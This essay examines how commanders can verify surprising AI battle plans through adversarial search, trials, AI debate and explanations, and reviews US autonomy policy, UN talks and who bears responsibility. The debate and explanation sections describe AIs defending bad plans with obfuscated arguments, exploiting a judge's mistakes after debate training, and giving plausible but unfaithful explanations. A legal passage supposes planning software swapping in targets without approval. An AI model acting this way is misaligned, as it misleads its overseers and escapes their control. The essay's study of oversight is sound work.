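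In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) extend the worry to officers, arguing that relying on similar AI systems reduces the variety of thinking an army needs to recognise deception and surprise. They did not measure this effect, but if they are right, calling in people when the AIs disagree will help less as those people learn from the same AIs.

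### A search for the reply that defeats the plan

Refuting a plan is easier than confirming it, so one check is to have a program try to defeat the plan. The program plays the enemy in a simulator, tries many replies and reports any that work. An officer who can't follow the plan may still understand a report that an enemy brigade would reach the bridge six hours before her tanks, and she can then check the distance and the state of the roads.

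If the search finds nothing, the plan is more likely to be good, but not certain to be. Suppose the search finds a defeating reply for 70 percent of bad plans and never for a good one. The 45 flagged errors then fall to 13.5, and the chance that a surviving plan is good rises from 31 to 60 percent. A second search would raise that chance to 83 percent if its misses were unrelated to the first's, but would leave it at 60 percent if it missed the same bad plans.

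The choice of opponent can even reverse the ranking of two plans, as it did when Huang and colleagues ran seven air-raid plans against three simulated enemies:

| | Enemy that makes no predictions | Enemy with ordinary training | Enemy trained to focus on bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 succeeds | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| Plan 3 succeeds | 84% | 50% | 53% |

Plan 1 did worst of the seven against the first enemy and best against the second, and Plan 3 did the reverse. The results against the second enemy are all multiples of ten percent, which suggests as few as ten battles per plan, so luck may explain part of the reversal.

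A serious search also takes time. The program that learned to beat KataGo played about a million games. At the speeds DARPA reports for SCEPTER, a million ten-day campaigns would take 100 to 1,000 days on one machine, or two and a half hours to a day on a thousand machines. That may be practical before a planned offensive, but not when a commander has 20 minutes.

The opponent should also have only the information the enemy could have. A program given the whole plan will defeat almost any surprise attack by waiting at the right place. If it has too little information, it will miss replies that a competent enemy would find.

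Nearly every plan fails against some reply, so the staff should run the same search on its own plan. If the replies the search finds defeat the machine's plan in 40 percent of battles and the staff's in 60 percent, the machine's plan is the better choice, at least in that simulator, even though it has a known weakness. Neither result covers enemy actions that the simulator leaves out.

### Small trials that can be undone

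A commander could check a strange plan by trying part of it where failure would do little harm. The X-62A's test pilots did something like this when they began with defensive manoeuvres and only later let the AI fly nose to nose with another jet. Artillery crews also start with trial shots, which they expect to miss, and use an observer's reports to correct their aim until they are confident enough to fire in earnest. Hill and Blair use this as an analogy for learning from disagreements between AIs, but it applies more literally to trying out part of a plan.

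The method suits decisions that an army makes over and over. Suppose a program recommends an odd route for supply convoys, and the enemy destroys 5 percent of convoys on the usual one. The army sends ten convoys by the new route and all of them arrive. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all ten would arrive about 60 percent of the time even if the new route were no safer. The chance of 60 arriving in a row on an equally dangerous route is under 5 percent. The trial also gives the army information about the real enemy that no simulator could provide, and the army can stop it after any loss.

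A small trial is a poor way to check a plan that depends on surprise, since it may give the plan away. If Grant had first sent one division across the Mississippi as a test, he might have lost it, and the Confederates would have known where to expect the rest. A successful trial can also be misleading, because a small force may get through where a large one would run out of food or block the roads, or the enemy may let it through to trap the main force later.

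### Debate before a human judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides who is right. For a battle plan, it could work like this:

1. One AI claims that the plan will succeed, and the other names an enemy reply that it says will defeat the plan.
2. The first AI names its answer to that reply, the second names the next enemy move, and so on.
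3. They stop when the dispute is about something the judge can check, such as whether the tanks still have fuel on the third morning.

The judge examines only one of the 100,000 ways the campaign could unfold. If both AIs play perfectly, that is enough, because the critic will choose one that defeats the plan if any exists. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a game with a reasonable limit on its length. The main requirement, stated in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), is that the honest side must be able to force the right verdict whatever the other side does.

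Real AIs do not play perfectly, so the critic may miss the reply that defeats the plan. Two copies of KataGo could have debated a ring position without either mentioning the danger. An AI can also defend a bad plan with a long argument that contains an error nobody can locate, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with progress on this problem. In their version of debate, one AI breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

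Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI adviser, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change.

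The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The debate group started below 50 percent, so its members would have improved even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The final score is consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92, and people tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The comparison with a single adviser also puts the adviser at a disadvantage, because it had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned to it, while a planning system would be defending a plan it had chosen.

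*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this problem by letting the AIs argue for their own conclusions. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic's help. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic didn't help in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

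This fits well with a search for defeating replies. A critic that shows an input on which code fails gives the judge something to test, just as a program that names an enemy move gives an officer something to look up. But Elasky and colleagues used problems whose answers a computer can check, and they don't know whether their result holds for less clear-cut questions. A staff can settle whether a bridge can carry tanks, but not whether the enemy general will lose his nerve.

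Using a panel of judges can raise or lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. When three copies of one AI model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In discussions among copies of that model, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, minority judges gave in more often when they were wrong, and discussion improved the results. A commander who wants several AIs to check a strange plan should therefore collect their verdicts before they see one another's answers.

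Debate may also become less reliable as AIs improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. Debate did best, but all four failed more often as the gap in ability grew. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AIs trained to win debates before a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. An AI that learns to persuade officers could likewise exploit their mistakes.

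### What an explanation adds

The obvious way to check a strange plan is to ask the program why it chose it. A good explanation identifies the fact the plan depends on. If the program recommends bombing the empty road because the enemy's only other bridge will be under repair on the sixth day, an officer can send a drone to look at that bridge. She may learn more from this than from another vote.

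An explanation can describe the war accurately but misstate why the program chose its plan. If the bridge is under repair and the enemy has no other way across, the plan may be good whatever led the program to it. A faithful explanation, one that gives the program's actual reasons, can reveal that the program chose the road because of an old map, or because its simulator ignores fuel. It also helps the officer predict when the program will next go wrong.

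Hill and Blair expect the most creative plans to be the hardest to explain faithfully, and warn that people may struggle to tell faithful explanations from made-up ones. They may be too pessimistic about what people can learn. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero had no explanation in words, yet they chose its moves more often after seeing how its plans continued. However, they could study those plans without the time pressure of an imminent battle.

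A plausible but false explanation can be worse than none. If a language model can write a convincing explanation for each of the 65 flagged plans, reading it doesn't help an officer tell good plans from bad, and the chance that a plan is good stays at 31 percent. But the officer will probably feel more confident, and may skip a check that would have helped.

She can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If she tells the program that the other bridge is open and it still recommends bombing the same road, the bridge was probably not the reason, or not the only one. If the recommendation changes, the explanation has passed one test. She should still send the drone to check the bridge, because the program may have based its recommendation on damage that the enemy repaired last week.

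## Who must decide, and who answers for the result

If an officer approves a plan she could only partly check and it fails, someone has to answer for the deaths it caused. American policy and the laws of war assign some of that responsibility, but governments have written most of their rules on military AI for weapons, not planning software.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and its last known update was in January 2023. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which can engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements for all of them (Breaking Defense, 2023).

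The main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, a person must assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that its use will comply with the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate by itself, so the requirement does not mean a human in the loop. A commander could send a drone to hunt for enemy radars for two hours without approving individual attacks.

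The phrase has no formal definition. Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations said it was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates. A ship under missile attack in the open sea has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a drone over a city may have an hour and thousands of people below it.

The directive also requires "extensive testing, reviews and management oversight", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need this senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a one-page flowchart of the decisions and a working group to help projects through them, but no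 major new limits.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon can waive the review and that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

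The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The Pentagon is also setting up a headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring its scattered drone projects together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. Congress has drafted its own rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but they may not become law.

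### Why planning software mostly falls outside

Suppose a program proposes that bombers strike 40 targets over three days, and a general approves the plan. A person has then selected the targets, at least formally, so the missiles are not autonomous weapons. The senior review therefore does not apply, even if the program chose every target and the general changed nothing.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover software that commands weapons, because the decision to strike increasingly happens there rather than in the drone. Under its proposal, the directive would apply to any agent that meets the existing definition, whether in a munition or in software. That would include a program that sends drones to attack without human approval. It would still leave out most planning tools, because a general has to approve their plans first. A rule that covered those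 tools would have to depend on how much the general really decides, judged, for example, by how long she spends on each target and how many she rejects.

How long an approval lasts can also be unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. A campaign plan can run for weeks. If a general approves its target list on Monday and the software replaces some targets on Wednesday without her approval, the software has begun to select targets by itself.

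The White House memorandum requires testing for every AI system used in national security, including planning software. It also required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard test methods within 120 days. But this general duty to test is weaker than the rule for autonomous weapons, which requires named officials to approve each one.

### The UN vote and the Geneva conference

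International talks also focus on weapons. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and names China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those that abstained.

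The vote could not start negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Only the treaty's members could do that, at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want.

A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to open negotiations in 2027, with three sessions totalling 25 days. The conference instead gave the experts two more years. According to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, they will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding.

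Supporters of a treaty worry that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where, which makes it hard to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations warn that nobody may be accountable for unlawful killings, and want rules in place before armies come to rely on the weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, says that a machine should never have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies, an objection that applies however accurate the machine is.

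Opponents reply that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States and Russia also object to a fixed timetable. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) compares the dispute to the one over nuclear arms, in which states with a powerful technology don't want to limit its use. Some American military leaders say the United States may have to build such weapons if its rivals do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

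The White House memorandum adds that AI can make operations more precise and so spare civilians. This may well be true when the target is right, but a precise missile will still hit a school if it is aimed there by mistake, as happened in Minab.

Decision-support systems seem to fall outside these talks. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", and the UN also refers to strikes without human intervention. A person who approves each target provides human input. Türk wants to ban weapons that select people as targets by themselves, whether by design or only in practice. That might cover a system whose operators approve everything it suggests, but governments have not agreed to his proposal.

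### The legal duties in an attack

Humanitarian law applies to an attack whether a person or a program proposed it. It gives those who plan or decide on the attack three main duties:

- Distinction: they may attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian buildings as such.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage they expect.
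- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

None of these duties requires a commander to know how a plan came about. She can confirm from photographs what a building is, and her staff can estimate how many people live around it, but the military advantage is harder to judge.

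Suppose a program's plan includes destroying a bridge, and the staff expects the strike to kill five civilians. If the stated reason is that enemy reserves will cross the bridge tomorrow, the staff can find out where those reserves are and weigh the five deaths against stopping them. But suppose the only reason given is that the strike raises the chance of capturing a town from 60 to 66 percent. The commander must then weigh the deaths against a six-point gain in a simulator, which is hard to call a concrete and direct advantage, and the estimate may be wrong. She may not even be able to show that the bridge is a lawful target, because a civilian bridge becomes one only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage.

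She could run the program again and forbid it to attack the bridge. If its best remaining plan endangers no civilians and has a 65 percent chance of success, she should choose that plan, because the strike would kill five people to raise the chance by one percentage point. If the chance falls to 30 percent, the bridge matters a great deal, at least in the simulator, and her staff knows where to look for the reason.

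A commander can therefore often meet her legal duties without understanding the whole plan. But if she expects a strike to kill civilians and cannot say what military advantage it would bring, she has no basis for calling it proportionate and should refuse it. An unusual route for a tank brigade raises fewer legal problems because moving tanks is not an attack, though she must still take care to spare civilians along the way.

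### Simpson's argument

Simpson asks who is responsible if a surprising plan fails, and he largely clears the commander of blame. His argument has five steps:

1. A surprising plan goes against the accepted principles of military planning, so she can't use those principles to judge it.
2. She has only the system's general record to go by.
3. Establishing that record was mainly the job of the people who developed, tested and approved the system.
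4. If she uses the system as they instructed and the result is bad, the responsibility rests mainly with them.
5. A commander has to achieve her objectives with as little risk as possible to her soldiers and to civilians. If her armed forces know that the system's plan does this better, she has a duty to follow it.

Simpson argues that a person can approve an action without being responsible for the result. He imagines a ship's gun that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds and fires only while a sailor holds down a button. The sailor approves every shot but has only five thousandths of a second for each. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to blame her for a mistake. In his view, a commander who can't judge a plan is in a similar position, even if she has more time.

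Some philosophers, including Robert Sparrow in 2007, have argued that nobody can be responsible for certain killings by autonomous weapons. Simpson thinks someone is always responsible, though perhaps nobody deserves blame. If officials approve a carefully tested system whose expected benefits justify its risks, they are responsible when it fails but may have done nothing wrong.

Simpson extends this to recommendations that surprise no one. A commander who relies on an approved system would get neither blame for its failures nor credit for its successes. He expects leadership to survive among the soldiers who do the fighting, but not in the headquarters that run campaigns, which would no longer produce commanders like Nelson or Patton.

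Simpson also considers an objection from medicine. If no one can explain a treatment that an AI recommends, a patient may refuse it and accept a lower chance of recovery, because the risk is hers. A commander who insisted on an explanation would be risking her soldiers' lives. They accepted danger when they joined and have to follow orders, so he argues that she may not expose them to more danger just to have a plan she can explain.

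### Testing the argument

Unlike the sailor, a commander may have hours and a large staff. She can't judge the whole plan, but she can check some of the facts it relies on. If she learns that a bridge has fallen and the program lacks that information, this can justify refusing the plan, however good the system's record is. Simpson accepts that she must confirm the system suits her situation, but thinks she can do little after that. This seems to underestimate her, since a system suited to a desert campaign can still be wrong about one road.

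The commander can also refuse unlawful effects. The officials who approved the system two years earlier knew nothing about the families who live beside this bridge, but she knows about them or can find out, and the legal duty falls on whoever plans or decides on the attack. Simpson includes civilians among the people she must protect, so the duty to comply that he proposes presumably stops short of a clearly unlawful strike. His argument is more convincing when an army loses a brigade because of a strange route than when a strike kills civilians whom the commander could have discovered.

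The duty to comply also depends on the armed forces knowing that the system's plan is better. A system with a good overall record may still have a much lower success rate for surprising plans, like the invented system in the first section. The armed forces would have to test such plans separately, which takes many trials. If the system's surprising plans succeeded 60 percent of the time and the staff's plans in the same situations 50 percent, testers would need nearly 400 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If one recommendation in ten were surprising, the system would have to make almost 4,000 recommendations to produce enough surprising plans for the test.

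A simulator could provide that many, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulator. Exercises with real troops could provide far fewer. So for most surprising plans, nobody will know that the machine's plan is better, and the commander will have no duty to follow it, though she may still decide that it is worth the risk.

Simpson's comparison with medicine also undervalues explanations. If a commander's staff have time to check the reason for a plan, they may discover that the plan is bad and save lives. Simpson treats an explanation as a softer value, one that a commander might have to accept worse results to get.

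In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Simpson doesn't blame the software either, but disagrees with the official about how much responsibility moves from the officer who uses the system to the people who approved it.

How an army assigns blame will affect which plans its commanders accept. If it punishes a general when a strange plan fails but forgives her when a conventional one does, she will refuse strange plans even when the evidence favours them. If it excuses everyone who followed the software, she has little reason to check the facts a plan depends on, such as whether a bridge is still standing. An inquiry could avoid both problems by asking what she could check in the time she had, and whether she did. It should also ask whether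 the officials who approved the system had tested surprising plans separately and told commanders the results.

### Machines that direct people

Simpson's commander still signs the orders, but if she had a duty to accept nearly every recommendation, the software would effectively be directing her soldiers. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predict this arrangement in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). They are responding to Scharre's idea of a centaur team, in which people make the decisions and machines add speed and precision. American policy rests on a similar idea when it requires human judgment over the use of force.

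Sparrow and Henschke think that in many future teams, an AI will give instructions and people will carry them out. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Their main reason is that computers are improving at analysis and planning faster than robots are improving at moving through mud, rubble and buildings. If so, soldiers may keep the physical work longer than the planning.

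The war in Ukraine provides evidence for both views. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so machines already do much of the dangerous physical work. But a strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, helps these crews share information and avoid one another's drones. If such software began assigning targets to pilots, the pilots would be part of a minotaur, even in a bunker far from the front. CSIS expects people to leave the front, first to operate the machines remotely and eventually to supervise them, which is closer to the centaur.

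A forecast that machines will direct people doesn't show that they should. But if teams directed by AI lost fewer soldiers, commanders would, by Simpson's argument, have a moral reason to use such teams. Sparrow and Henschke's minotaurs could therefore come about as officers accept one good recommendation after another, without any government deciding to put machines in command.

The rules for autonomous weapons would hardly apply to such a team, because its weapons could be ordinary rifles. Suppose a program tells a soldier through his headset to fire at the third window on the left. The program chose the target, but the soldier pulls the trigger, so Directive 3000.09 would not treat the rifle as an autonomous weapon. The soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but he may not know who is behind the window. If it was a family, a court could try him or the officer who told him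 to follow the program, but not the program itself.
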